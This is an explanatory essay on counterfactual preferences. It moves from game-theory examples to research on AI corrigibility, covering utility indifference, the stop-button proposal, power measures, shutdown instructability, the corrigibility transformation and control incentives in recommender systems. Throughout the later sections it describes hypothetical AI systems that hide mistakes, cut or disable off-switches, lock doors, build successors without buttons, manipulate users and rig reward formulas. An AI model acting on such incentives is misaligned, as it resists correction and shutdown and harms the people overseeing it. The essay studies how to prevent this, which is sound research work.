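Economists often represent uncertainty about preferences with a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. In the simplest version here, Column knows what she wants, and Row only assigns probabilities to what she wants. If Row thinks the probability that she wants L is t, his expected payoff is 3t from U and 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t from D, so he plays U if t is above one half. If she in fact wants R, he gets 0 if he was 90% confident that she wanted L, and 1 if he was 40% confident. The model gives an answer because it specifies that only Column knows her preference. The Stanford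 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that players in such games are uncertain about the payoffs and about one another's beliefs about them, and that everyone is assumed to choose optimally.

### When the game has several solutions

Specifying who adapts isn't always enough. Suppose Column now wants only to match Row, so she gets 1 if they play U and L or D and R, and 0 otherwise. Both players know this before they choose. There are three equilibria:

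- They play U and L, and Row gets 3.
- They play D and R, and Row gets 1.
- Each chooses at random with equal probabilities, and Row gets 1.5 on average.

In the random equilibrium, U gives Row 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and D gives him 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so he is indifferent between them. Column matches him half the time whichever letter she plays.

Hammond and colleagues define the answer to such a question as the whole set, which here is 3, 1 and 1.5. You can still draw some conclusions from a set, such as that Row gets at least 1 in every equilibrium. You could also assign each equilibrium a probability and take an average, but the description of the game doesn't include those probabilities.

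Game theorists have proposed many ways to rule out implausible equilibria. One well-known test is trembling-hand perfection, which an equilibrium passes if it would survive players occasionally making mistakes. All three equilibria pass. You could instead assume that people keep doing what they were doing if it is still an equilibrium, which gives 3, or that Row plays the act with the better worst case and Column expects this. In that case Row plays D, Column plays R, and Row gets 1. Both assumptions are reasonable, but each adds something to the game. Without some such assumption, the payoff isn't well defined, even though you know exactly what both players want and know.

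If the players randomise, a change in Column's preferences can change Row's behaviour but not her own. Suppose she still wants to match but now values (D, R) at 2 and (U, L) at 1. In the random equilibrium, Row must keep her indifferent between L and R, so he now has to play U two thirds of the time. Column's probabilities stay at one half, because they have to keep Row indifferent and his payoffs are the same. Row therefore plays D less often, even though Column has become keener on (D, R). It is hard to believe that people would react this way without a lot of practice, since Row gains nothing himself by changing his probabilities.

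Working out what would have happened in a particular past game requires another assumption. Suppose Column originally valued both matches equally, the players randomised, and they happened to play D and L, which gave Row a payoff of 2. What would Row have got if Column had preferred D and R in the way just described and the players had still been in the random equilibrium?

Row's probability of playing U would have been two thirds instead of one half. He might randomise by picking a number between 0 and 1 and playing U if it is below his probability of U. Since he played D, the number was above one half, which leaves a one-third chance that it was below two thirds. Hammond and colleagues treat a player's random choices under different rules as independent, so the chance that he would have played U is two thirds. On their approach, Column would still have played L because her rule hasn't changed.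 Row's expected payoff is then 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 2 = 2.33 if he uses a single number, and 2.67 if his choices are independent. The single number is an assumption, like the single resistance score in the jazz example, since both accounts fit everything Row does.

Problems of information and of multiple equilibria can occur together. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, taken from the economist Michael Spence, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm then decides whether to hire her. The firm knows whether she went, but not whether she is hard-working or lazy. The two types are equally likely. A job is worth 5 to her, and going to university lowers her payoff by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

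In one kind of equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the worker gets 5. In another, only hard workers go, and they go half the time, so the worker gets 4 on average. In the third, everyone goes because the firm is reluctant to hire anybody who hasn't, and the worker gets 3.5.

Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work. The firm does best to hire everyone, so the worker gets 4.25 on average, which is 5 minus half the average cost of university. If the firm doesn't know, suppose it still follows its rule from the equilibrium in which everyone goes to university. It hires every graduate, but it hires non-graduates at most 60% of the time. The worker then gets between 1.75 and 3.25 on average. The original equilibrium doesn't determine where in this range her payoff falls, because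 the firm never met anyone without a degree.

Mishra and colleagues add hidden changes in preferences to the same story. The worker might have another job offer the firm doesn't know about, and the firm might have new hiring quotas it hasn't disclosed. Each side would then be responding to preferences the other no longer has.

### If you played differently, would she?

To check that U is Row's best reply, we compared it with D while holding Column's act fixed. Nash equilibrium always uses this comparison, but the claim that Column's act would stay fixed is a counterfactual assumption that one might question.

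Stalnaker holds in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that games need no special theory of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison of other people's acts to "chance events, natural disasters and acts of God". On this view, Column's preferences matter to Row only because they help him predict what she will do. This fits the missing arrow in the causal game.

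Stalnaker warns that even when players choose independently, one player's choice can be evidence about another's. If you see one of two drivers from the same town keep left on an unmarked road, you may reasonably become more confident that the other will too, even though the drivers can't see each other.

Stalnaker also describes what players should believe after an event they were certain wouldn't happen. If Row gives R probability zero and then sees Column play it, he can't update by the usual formula, so Stalnaker has each player rank the possibilities they have ruled out. Row might rank "she wanted R all along" above "she wanted L but made a mistake", or the other way round. The ranking doesn't affect his beliefs before the game, but after he sees R, it changes what he predicts she will do next time.

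In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013), the other players may change their strategies if you change yours. Halpern and Pass call players "translucent" if others might notice a change of plan and respond to it. They observe that earlier work on counterfactuals in games, including Stalnaker's, held the others' strategies fixed.

In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a gain of r, and being sued costs p, which is much larger. If each firm holds the other's decision fixed, both sue. But each has to discuss its plans with its board, and its decision leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If a firm expects the other to cooperate unless it learns of a planned lawsuit, suing is worth r − εp and cooperating is worth 0. With r = 1, p = 20 and a 10% chance of a leak, suing is worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, so both firms cooperate.

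Halpern and Pass use a function that takes the actual situation and a different strategy for one player, and gives the situation that would result if that player switched to it. The other players may act differently in the new situation. A player is rational if she expects her current strategy to do at least as well as any other would if she switched to it.

It is much harder to show that a strategy is irrational when players are translucent, meaning that each thinks the others might act differently if she switched strategies. Normally, you can rule out cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma because defecting is better whatever the other player does. But a translucent player may cooperate because she believes the other player would do something different if she defected. You can rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy,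 in which case Halpern and Pass call it minimax dominated. They prove that if every player is rational, believes the others would be rational even if she switched, believes that they believe the same, and so on, then the possible strategies are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated ones.

In the original game between Row and Column, this still gives an answer. Column gets 1 for L and 0 for R whatever Row does, so R is minimax dominated. Row can then be sure that Column would play L even if he switched, so U is his only rational choice. But no strategy is minimax dominated in the matching game, and cooperating is not minimax dominated in the example of the two firms. Repeatedly removing minimax dominated strategies sometimes narrows the options a lot. Suppose two people each name a whole number from 1 to 3. Both get the lower number, and whoever names the higher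 one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 gives at most 1, while any other number gives at least 1.5, so 1 is minimax dominated. Once 1 is removed, 2 gives at most 2 and 3 gives at least 2.5, so both people name 3.

The theorem permits so much because players may believe almost anything about how others would react. Halpern and Pass suggest limiting how much a player's beliefs about the others may change when she considers switching, but they leave most of this to later work. Fourny (2017) studies the other extreme, where players are fully transparent and predict one another perfectly.

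Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs you c and gives the other player b. Suppose you intend to cooperate, you think the other player will cooperate with probability β, and you think she would notice a switch to defecting with probability α and then defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c to you, and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. You should therefore cooperate if

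αβb ≥ c

With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, b is 2 and c is 1. If you are 80% confident that the other player will cooperate, you should cooperate if she has at least a 62.5% chance of noticing a switch. A causal decision theorist can accept this, because here your switch would cause her to defect.

The formula correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is higher or the cost is lower. But the experiments are usually anonymous and run on computers, so the other player can't notice anything. Capraro and Halpern answer that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often can tell. They cite evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous, perhaps by making them feel more translucent. If this is true, it explains why people cooperate in the laboratory but doesn't show that they are right to.

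The formula also depends on what you were going to do. Suppose you intend to defect, and you don't think the other player would reward you for switching to cooperation. Switching would then lower your payoff by c, so you should defect. Two people with the same payoffs and the same opinion of the other player could both be rational and act differently because they started with different intentions.

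### When the other player is like you

The other player's act might also be correlated with yours because she thinks as you do, even if she can't observe you, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Lewis (1979) argues that a replica's decision can serve as the prediction in Newcomb's problem, even if nobody uses it to predict your decision.

*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023) quotes David Lewis's description of the dilemma as "two Newcomb problems side by side" and discusses two critics. Sobel accepts that many prisoner's dilemmas are also Newcomb problems but doubts that all are. Bermúdez thinks the structures of the two problems conflict at a deeper level.

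If you accept the comparison, you have to be careful when you suppose that your replica wanted something else. She may be a good guide to your choice partly because she wants what you want. If you learn that she would rather cooperate, that is evidence that you would too. But if you intervene to give her that preference, it is no evidence about you, and it makes the two of you less alike. So if you change only her preferences, you can't assume that she will still match you 99% of the time.

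### Wants that other people can see

If other players respond to what they think you want, then your preferences can affect your payoff even before you act on them. Mishra and colleagues discuss the related case of commitment, using this game. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

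The leader does better by playing T whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader commits to B and the follower sees this, he plays R and she gets 3. She does even better by committing to toss a coin between T and B. The follower still prefers R, so she gets 3.5 on average. The best commitment is to play T two thirds of the time, which gives her about 3.67 if the follower plays R when he is indifferent.

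If the follower can't see the commitment to B, he still plays L. The leader then gets 1, which is less than if she had made no commitment. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their payoff table gives 1.)

A preference can have the same effect as a commitment. Suppose the leader enjoys playing B enough to add 2 to its value for her. Depending on what the follower does, B is then worth 3 or 5 to her and T is worth 2 or 4, respectively, so she plays B whatever she expects him to do. We keep the original table as the scoring utility to find out whether this taste is good for her by her original standards. She scores 3 if the follower can see what she likes and 1 if he assumes she has ordinary tastes. If he sees her taste with probability v, she scores 3v + (1 − v) = 1 + 2v on average, which is better than the 2 she would get with ordinary tastes if v is above one half.

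A visible taste could also determine the outcome of the matching game. If Row likes U enough to play it whatever Column does, and Column can see this, she plays L. The other two equilibria disappear, and Row's payoff in his original table is 3.

Economists have studied whether evolution would favour such tastes. In their models, people act on what they want, but a separate set of evolutionary payoffs determines how fast each type of person multiplies. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that a population can settle only on efficient behaviour if people can see one another's preferences, and only on a Nash equilibrium of the game with the evolutionary payoffs if they can't.

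Suppose everyone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and a few people arrive who don't care how the game turns out and can recognise one another. They are willing to defect against everybody else, so they do no worse than the others in those games. They are also willing to cooperate with one another, so they do better on average and become more common. Universal defection is therefore not stable. If nobody could see preferences, the newcomers couldn't tell whom to cooperate with.

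Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel reached a more general conclusion the same year. They studied distortions, which are differences between what a player wants and the payoffs that determine her success. In almost every game of the kind they studied, and for almost every type of distortion, some degree of distortion helps the player because of how her opponents respond. Evolution therefore wouldn't lead people to want exactly what makes them successful. They found that this can still hold when others see preferences imperfectly.

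These results depend on the other players seeing what someone really wants, not just a sign of it. In the commitment game, a leader who likes B gets 3 by the original table, but one who only seems to like B and then plays T gets 4. If enough leaders learned to pretend, followers would have no reason to respond to the signs, and really liking B would again lower the leader's payoff by 1.

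## Can an agent be scored on what would happen if a person wanted otherwise?

The players in the last section cared about one another's wants only because those wants affected what the others did. The designers of an AI system can write a person's wants directly into the utility function that scores the system. They have mostly tried this to build a system that lets people stop it and gains nothing by changing whether they want to stop it.

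In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors called such a system corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) summarises their requirements. The system should shut down when somebody presses a button, and it should neither prevent nor cause that press. Any agents it builds should meet the same requirements. The system should otherwise pursue some ordinary goal.

Suppose the system gets utility 0.8 from finishing its work and r from shutting down. If someone will press the shutdown button with probability p, the system's expected utility is 0.8(1 − p) + rp. When r is below 0.8, the system gains by lowering p, perhaps by hiding its mistakes or cutting a wire. When r is above 0.8, it gains by raising p, perhaps by frightening people. When r is exactly 0.8, p makes no difference.

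No fixed r will do, though, because the work can go well or badly. The system should prefer good work worth 0.8 to poor work worth 0.5, but it shouldn't give up anything to swap either for a shutdown, or the reverse. One score for shutting down can't equal both 0.8 and 0.5. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* concludes that the desired behaviour requires a gap in the system's preferences, which no standard expected-utility maximiser can have.

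### Paying the system to stop

Stuart Armstrong suggested in 2010 that r should vary with the system's prospects, and the 2015 paper developed the idea. Under this method, called utility indifference, a system that gets a request to stop also gets a reward that makes up for what it loses by stopping. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write the compensation as

f = E[R_N | H=1] − E[R_S | H=0]

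H=0 means that a person asks the system to stop, and H=1 means that she doesn't. R_N is the utility of the system's normal work, and R_S is the utility of shutting down. If R_N averages 0.8 and R_S averages 0, the compensation added to R_S is 0.8, so the system expects a utility of 0.8 however likely she is to ask it to stop.

In effect, the system plans as if nobody will ever ask it to stop. Suppose maintaining the shutdown mechanism lowers the system's score from 0.8 to 0.79. The system then lets the mechanism decay. It also has no reason to ensure people can stop any helpers it builds, or to tell people what they would need to know to decide well. Hudson also mentions that the system's compensation goes up if it convinces itself, just before a shutdown, that its work was about to go very well.

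Another problem is that the formula conditions on the request. E[R_N | H=1] is the utility we should expect after learning that nobody asked the system to stop. Suppose the work is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 1, or fail, which is worth 0. If requests are independent of success, the conditional expectation is 0.5. But if the system arranges for somebody to press the stop button whenever the work fails, then no request means the work succeeded, and the expectation rises to 1. This doubles the system's score even though the work fails as often as before.

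Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) replaces the conditioning with interventions:

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)]

Rigging the button no longer helps the system, because the intervention sets the request whether the work succeeds or fails. The second term also gives the system a reason to maintain the shutdown mechanism. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a related idea of Chris Olah's. For example, a system would maximize its reward signal but ignore any effect it could have by rewriting the program that computes the signal.

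Intervening has a drawback too, because it makes the system ignore warnings. Suppose the system sees people walking towards the button. It can spend the next minute preparing for a safe shutdown, which is worth 1 if they press and nothing if they don't, or it can carry on working, which is worth 2 if they don't press and nothing if they do. Preparing scores 0 + 1 and working scores 2 + 0, so it carries on working. The footsteps are good evidence that people will request a shutdown, but they don't affect the scores, which are calculated as if somebody set the request from outside.

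### Supposing that somebody wants to stop it

An author who posts on the forum LessWrong as tailcalled (2021), in *Stop button*, proposed a formula of the same shape that supposes something about people's wishes instead of their requests. For any variable X, let X_s be the value it would have if a person tried to press the stop button, and X_f the value it would have if nobody did. Let B be 1 if the button goes down and the system stops, within a minute or so, and 0 otherwise. V is whatever utility function the system had to begin with. The new utility function is

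U = B_s + V_f

W is 1 if anybody wants to stop the system and 0 if nobody does. B_s is the value of B under do(W=1), and V_f is the value of V under do(W=0). The system's scoring utility, U, is the sum of these two counterfactual payoffs, in which the variable being set is a preference. Both payoffs always count toward the score, even though W cannot be 0 and 1 at the same time.

Here are some invented scores:

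| What the system does | B, if somebody wants to stop it | V, if nobody does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button working | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Destroys the button | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The system gains nothing by destroying the button in the V column, where nobody was going to press it, or by pressing it in the B column, where somebody was going to press it anyway. Talking people into or out of pressing it changes neither column, because each column stipulates what they want. The system even has a reason to protect the button. If people are so pleased with the system that they plan to destroy the button, the system can keep its extra point by persuading them not to.

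To calculate these scores, the system needs a model of the world in which one can identify and replace people's desire to press the button. tailcalled imagines separate models of physics and of people, connected only through people's bodies, so that a designer could swap in people who want something else. These people would have to try to stop the system in ways that real people might. Otherwise, it could learn to allow only some odd, unnatural way of pressing the button. The formula also leaves open when they start wanting to stop it. A later version therefore averages over a range S of ways of wanting to stop the system and a range F of ways of not wanting to:

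U = E[B_s over S] + E[V_f over F]

This is the same problem as in the jazz example, where "if she had liked jazz" had no single payoff until we specified how she came to like it.

### Faults the author found

*Stop button* lists excessive monitoring among its proposal's weaknesses. A person who wants to press the button might trip on the way, so B_s is slightly below 1. The system can raise B_s by watching everybody closely for signs that they want to press the button, then pressing it for them. The author doesn't find this terrible, but would prefer a system less obsessed with the button.

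Delegation is a more serious problem. B records only whether this system stops, so the system loses nothing by building a second machine that has no button and carries on with the same plan. It may even gain a little, because a falling branch could press the button when nobody wants it pressed, and the second machine would then finish the work. In one of the post's scenarios, people stop a system that is turning the world into paper clips, but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both B_s and V_f are high. The author suggests penalizing the system's overall impact on the world, but doesn't work out the details.

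The dead can't want to press a button, so the system also gains by keeping people alive, possibly in conditions worse than death. And since V_f is defined for the case where no human tries to stop the system, the definition, read literally, requires everyone to agree to let it run. The designer could count only certain people, but would then have to choose them.

Finally, the threat of the button doesn't improve the system's behaviour. The system's calculations leave out the possibility that doing something awful would make people want to stop it, because they treat people's wishes as independent of its actions. If V is a bad goal, the system pursues it until somebody intervenes.

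### Wishes that have causes

Soares replied to the post with a series of objections, one of which was that real wishes have causes and the supposed ones don't. Suppose the system starts to build a machine that will kill everyone, because V happens to favour that, and the people watching are horrified and want to stop it. Soares asked why the system wouldn't lock the doors, given that these people want to stop it because of what they have seen, and its utility function covers only wishes that come from an outside intervention.

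tailcalled answered that supposing something already true changes nothing. If people are already trying to press the button, then B_s is simply B, and locking the doors makes it 0. With the scores above, the system would get 0.8 for locking them and 1.8 for leaving them open.

That is a good answer for a system that calculates U correctly. But the plan was to train a system on simulated scenarios, where the result depends on how the simulated people come by their wishes. Suppose they always start wanting to stop the system for no visible reason. A system could then follow the rule "let people stop me if their wish has no visible cause, and lock the doors if it has one". This rule would score 1.8 in the simulations, the same as full obedience, but in reality it would block everybody who had a reason to press the button. tailcalled proposed running the system for a while before imposing the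 wish, so that it could do whatever alarming things it was inclined to do. Some imposed wishes would then follow a provocation, and the rule would lose points for locking the doors.

Soares also objected that the system would look for signs of which supposition applied, because only B matters in simulations where people want to stop it and only V matters in the others. It could frighten people on purpose, and if they still didn't reach for the button, it could conclude that something was holding them back and pursue V without any precautions.

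According to tailcalled, this wouldn't work because the simulation fixes people's wishes whatever the system does, so frightening them reveals no more than waiting would. But the post had also suggested letting the simulated people react normally for a while before fixing their wishes, which would make frightening them informative. tailcalled agreed that this was a mistake. In the corrected version, people in some simulations never want to stop the system. In the others, they want to at some point, possibly only after a long time, but never because of what the system does.

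After several more rounds, Soares reformulated the idea as a system that acts as if people's desire to stop it rises and falls for reasons unconnected with its behaviour. Its utility is B if that desire ever passes a threshold, and V if it never does. He thought this had "the core of a good idea in it", because such a system has no reason to deceive people about whether its aims conflict with theirs.

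Soares still disliked making a system act on a false belief, partly because other people could exploit the false belief. Suppose the system puts the chance that anybody will want to stop it today at 1%, whatever it does. It would then accept a bet at 50 to 1 that nobody will, even if it was about to do something alarming. He also doubted that training would produce such a system. A capable system learns a great deal about physical causes, including people, and would probably notice that people react to it.

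At first tailcalled thought that a neural network could learn to make an exception for this one kind of human behaviour, but conceded in a later post that the objection is strong for anything more complicated than a stop button. The example in that post is a system that plans the food for a meetup. In each training run, the simulation picks a dish, has people ask for it at random moments, and scores the system by whether they get it. Real people tend to object just after the system has suggested something. If each objection had a one in ten chance of being timed that way by coincidence, six in a row would have a one in a million chance. Training runs would therefore almost never contain such a series, and would hardly penalise a system that concluded from it that people were only reacting to its suggestions. That system would then have no reason to treat their objections as evidence of which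 dish it was supposed to provide.

A stop button mostly avoids this problem because the system should shut down at the first sign that somebody wants it to, which leaves it little time to detect that real people differ from the simulated ones.

### How much power does a person have?

In the discussion below the post, tailcalled also sketched a more general scheme. One would draw preferences at random, give them to simulated people, and score the system by how well it satisfied those preferences. In 2024 the AI researcher Max Harms used a similar average to define how much power a person has. His measure is how well outcomes satisfy some values when the person's acts flow from those values, minus how well they do when her acts flow from other values:

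power = E[v(d(a, v′))] − E[v(d(a′, v′))]

The values v and v′ are independent random draws from a fixed range of possibilities. A person with values v would do act a, and a person with values v′ would do act a′. If a person with values v′ does a, the outcome is d(a, v′). In both terms, the outcome is judged by v.

Suppose a restaurant serves pizza and salad. Half of the possible customers want pizza and half want salad, and each scores her favourite 1 and the other dish 0.

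| | When the order flows from v | When it flows from v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get what they order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone has to order pizza | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The waiter ignores orders and reads minds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When people can choose from the menu, an order based on the values v always brings the dish that v favours, while an order based on v′ brings that dish only half the time, when v′ happens to be the same as v. If everyone has to order pizza, the dish is the same whichever values the order is based on.

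In the last row, customers always get their favourite dish, but they have no power because their orders have no effect. Harms intended this result. In his example, he counts a queen as powerless when her servants always bring her favourite food whatever she asks for. The formula gives this answer because the customer's actual values are v′ in both terms, so the waiter serves what v′ favours even when the order comes from v.

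Harms also had a reason to fix the range of possible values in advance. Suppose we used the real proportions instead, and 90% of customers wanted pizza. Two random customers would then have the same taste with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the power of a working menu would be only 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. A system could raise that to 0.5 by persuading people to like salad until the town was evenly split. (The fixed range removes this incentive but doesn't forbid changing people's values, so Harms added a separate penalty for that.)

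The next year, Harms described a serious flaw in the measure. The measure subtracts the second term, so a system can score well by making things terrible in the cases that term covers. Suppose the waiter can read minds and can also serve poison, which every customer scores −10. He serves poison when the order matches the customer's taste, and otherwise serves what she ordered. In the second term, the order always matches, so the average is −10. In the first, it matches half the time, so the average is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5. The customers' power is then −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, eleven times its value with a working menu, even though in reality nearly everyone orders what she wants and so gets poisoned.

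One repair is to drop the second term. The working menu then scores 1, the other two rows of the table 0.5, and the poisoner −4.5, which is the right order for this restaurant. But Harms noticed that when a person's instructions are ambiguous, a system that maximises the first term alone scores higher by doing what most possible people would want, which might include gathering resources and influence she never asked for. He recommended abandoning the formula.

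### Conditions for being in control

Carey and Everitt define what it would take for a person to be in control of a system and ask which methods achieve it, rather than looking for a quantity to maximise. In their example, a chatbot talks to somebody who is equally likely to enjoy the conversation or dislike it. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she enjoys it and −1 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. The chatbot can choose whether to manipulate her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then whether to obey her request. If it doesn't manipulate her and does obey, her average payoff is 0.5.

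They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if somebody intervened to make the person ask it to stop, it would certainly stop.
- Vigilance: the person always asks it to stop when, given what she knows, continuing would be worse for her than stopping.
- Caution: stopping it would leave her with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level.

Together these guarantee that the system does her no harm on average. She asks it to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and it does. So she does at least as well as if it always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is worth at least 0. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that she would never dare to stop it.

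The definition allows other kinds of manipulation. A system could cure cancer and also talk people into giving it more computing power, as long as the cure outweighed the harm.

A system could also stop at the right times without being obedient. Suppose the chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It stops exactly when she would want it to, and she still averages 0.5. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. To distinguish it from real control, they ask what would happen if the user wanted something else, a test suggested by the AI researcher Alex Turner. They intervene on her utility function and on how she makes requests, while keeping the system's decision rule the same. The system is non-obstructive if she would still do at least as well as if it had shut down.

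The manipulative chatbot fails the test because, if the user's only wish were for it to obey her, she would get −1, but she would have got 0 if it had stopped. Carey and Everitt prove that a system passes for every change in the person's wishes that doesn't make her less vigilant if and only if it is obedient and keeps her vigilant. The system doesn't have to be cautious, because the test only compares it with shutting it down. So even someone whose wishes never change has a reason to care about this counterfactual, since it distinguishes a system she controls from one that happens to give her what she wants.

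Causal indifference can fail these conditions. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the system gets a small bonus for manipulating its user. The formula removes any gain from changing her request but not the bonus, so the system manipulates her. She then sometimes fails to ask it to stop when she should, and averages −0.25. To prove that causal indifference leads to shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt have to assume that the system's best decision rule will keep the user vigilant and be cautious. The formula in *Stop button* needs a similar assumption. If flattering people raised V_f from 0.8 to 0.85, a system using the formula would flatter them, even if that made them less willing to press the button.

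### Supposing that the wish has no effect

Hudson starts from a different supposition. Instead of asking what would happen if people wanted to change the system's goal, the method asks what would happen if the system could refuse the change at no cost. An update here is any change to the goal that people send through the proper channels, including an order to shut down. In each situation s, the system chooses an act a and also chooses whether to accept updates (i = 1) or reject them (i = 0). Its reward is

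R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, 0) + δi

Q(s, a, 0) is the total future reward the original goal would lead it to expect from doing a and rejecting updates, and δ is a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose the work is worth 0.8, disabling the off-switch first would cost 0.1, and the bonus is 0.01:

| | Reject updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Disable the off-switch, then do the work | 0.70 | 0.71 |

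The original goal is defined as if rejecting updates required no effort or resources, so it gives the system no reason to spend any on disabling the switch. The bonus then makes accepting updates the better choice. The system considers only its reward for the present step, so it doesn't resist an update to collect more rewards later. Q already includes the long-term value of the work. The reward can arrive after the system chooses an act but before it carries the act out, so the system also can't gain from the kind of self-deception that utility indifference encourages.

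To deal with delegation, Hudson also lets the system reject updates to every agent it creates, and penalises it for creating agents that aren't corrigible. This requires a list of the acts that create such agents, which could be hard to draw up in practice.

Hudson tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, and could disable them. It was meant to disable the tile that sent improper signals and leave the proper one alone. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour. Setting r, the reward for being updated, to a large value also worked fairly well, but too high an r often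 led agents to ignore ripe fruit beside them and seek the update instead.

One advantage of the method is that nobody needs to model what people would do if they wanted something else. But it only removes the incentive to give up reward to avoid updates. Hudson notes that it doesn't strictly rule out an act that prevents updates without losing reward. By the same reasoning, if a shortcut worth 0.85 happened to destroy the off-switch, the system would take it, because the shortcut scores 0.86 with the bonus and doing the work normally scores 0.81. Under the formula in *Stop button*, the shortcut would score 0 + 0.85 and leaving the switch alone would score 1 + 0.8, so the system would leave the switch alone.

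## Can an agent ignore its influence on what a person wants?

A system can gain by changing what people want even if nobody thinks of switching it off. *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender that earns a point for each click. Its designers never asked it to change anybody's mind, but doing so may be a good way to get clicks.

Suppose a recommender system can show a user either a plain or an angry post about politics today, and will show her another post tomorrow. She clicks on the plain post with probability 0.6 and on the angry one with probability 0.5. The plain post doesn't change her opinions, so her chance of clicking tomorrow is 0.6. The angry post hardens her opinions, which makes her more predictable and raises tomorrow's chance to 0.9. Over the two days, showing the plain post leads to 1.2 clicks on average and showing the angry post leads to 1.4, so the system shows the angry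 post.

### When does an agent gain by changing an opinion?

The angry post does worse today and makes up for it tomorrow, through the user's opinions. To isolate that route, Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, imagine giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through her opinions, and the other influences it in every other way. The expected clicks over both days are then:

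| | Opinions as after the plain post | Opinions as after the angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else as after the plain post | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Everything else as after the angry post | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Hardening her opinions adds 0.3 in either row, so the system has a control incentive over them. In general, let a* be the agent's best act and X(a) the value that X would have under act a. The agent has a control incentive over X if, for some act a,

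E[U(a*, X(a))] ≠ E[U(a*)]

The angry post is the best act here, with a payoff of 1.4. Its payoff would be only 1.1 if she had the opinions she would have after the plain post.

You can often rule out a control incentive without any numbers. An agent can have one over a variable only if arrows in the causal graph lead from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. He has a control incentive over how green his grass is. He would also like to control the weather, but he has no control incentive over it because no arrow leads from the sprinkler to the weather.

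A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If hardened opinions made some clicks more likely and others less likely by the same amount, the recommender would gain nothing by hardening them. The test can also miss something when other parts of a system adapt. Some learning systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so a graph of a single decision shows no incentive for the actor to control anything further along. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward.

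### Scoring a post without its effect on her opinions

The user's opinions affect the recommender's utility only because they lead to clicks. The utility function has no term for the opinions themselves, so there is no such term to delete. A designer could add a penalty for bad opinions, but someone would then have to decide which opinions are bad.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. There may be no right ranking of political opinions, for example, or we may not trust a system's designers to write one down. A share price is also delicate, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal market manipulation. They propose leaving delicate things out of the reward and removing the agent's incentive to control them.

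They do this by scoring each act with what they call a path-specific objective. It is the nested counterfactual payoff from the jazz example, with a whole series of later opinions in place of one taste. For the recommender, you choose a baseline act ā, such as the plain post, and a decision rule for the system to follow from tomorrow onwards. If Z(ā) stands for the opinions the user would develop after the baseline act, the score of an act a is

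U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā)

where every term uses the same background numbers. The subtracted term is the same for every act, so the agent can simply choose the act with the highest U(a, Z(ā)). In the table above, this score uses only the left column, where the plain post wins by 1.2 to 1.1.

Holding her opinions at Z(ā) removes every directed path in the model from the act to her opinions. By the graphical test, an agent that maximises this score therefore has no control incentive over them. It can still observe her opinions and choose posts to suit them. It also has no reason to keep her opinions as they are, whereas an agent that wanted to preserve them might try to stop her from talking to her friends.

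### Where the held preferences come from

Somebody has to supply Z(ā), and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of doing so:

| Method | Preferences used in the score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those the user would develop if the system followed a default rule | A trustworthy default rule and a good simulation |
| State baseline | Those she would develop by an assumed pattern of drift | Knowledge of how such preferences usually change |
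| Fixed state | Those she has at the start | A record of them, and little expected change |

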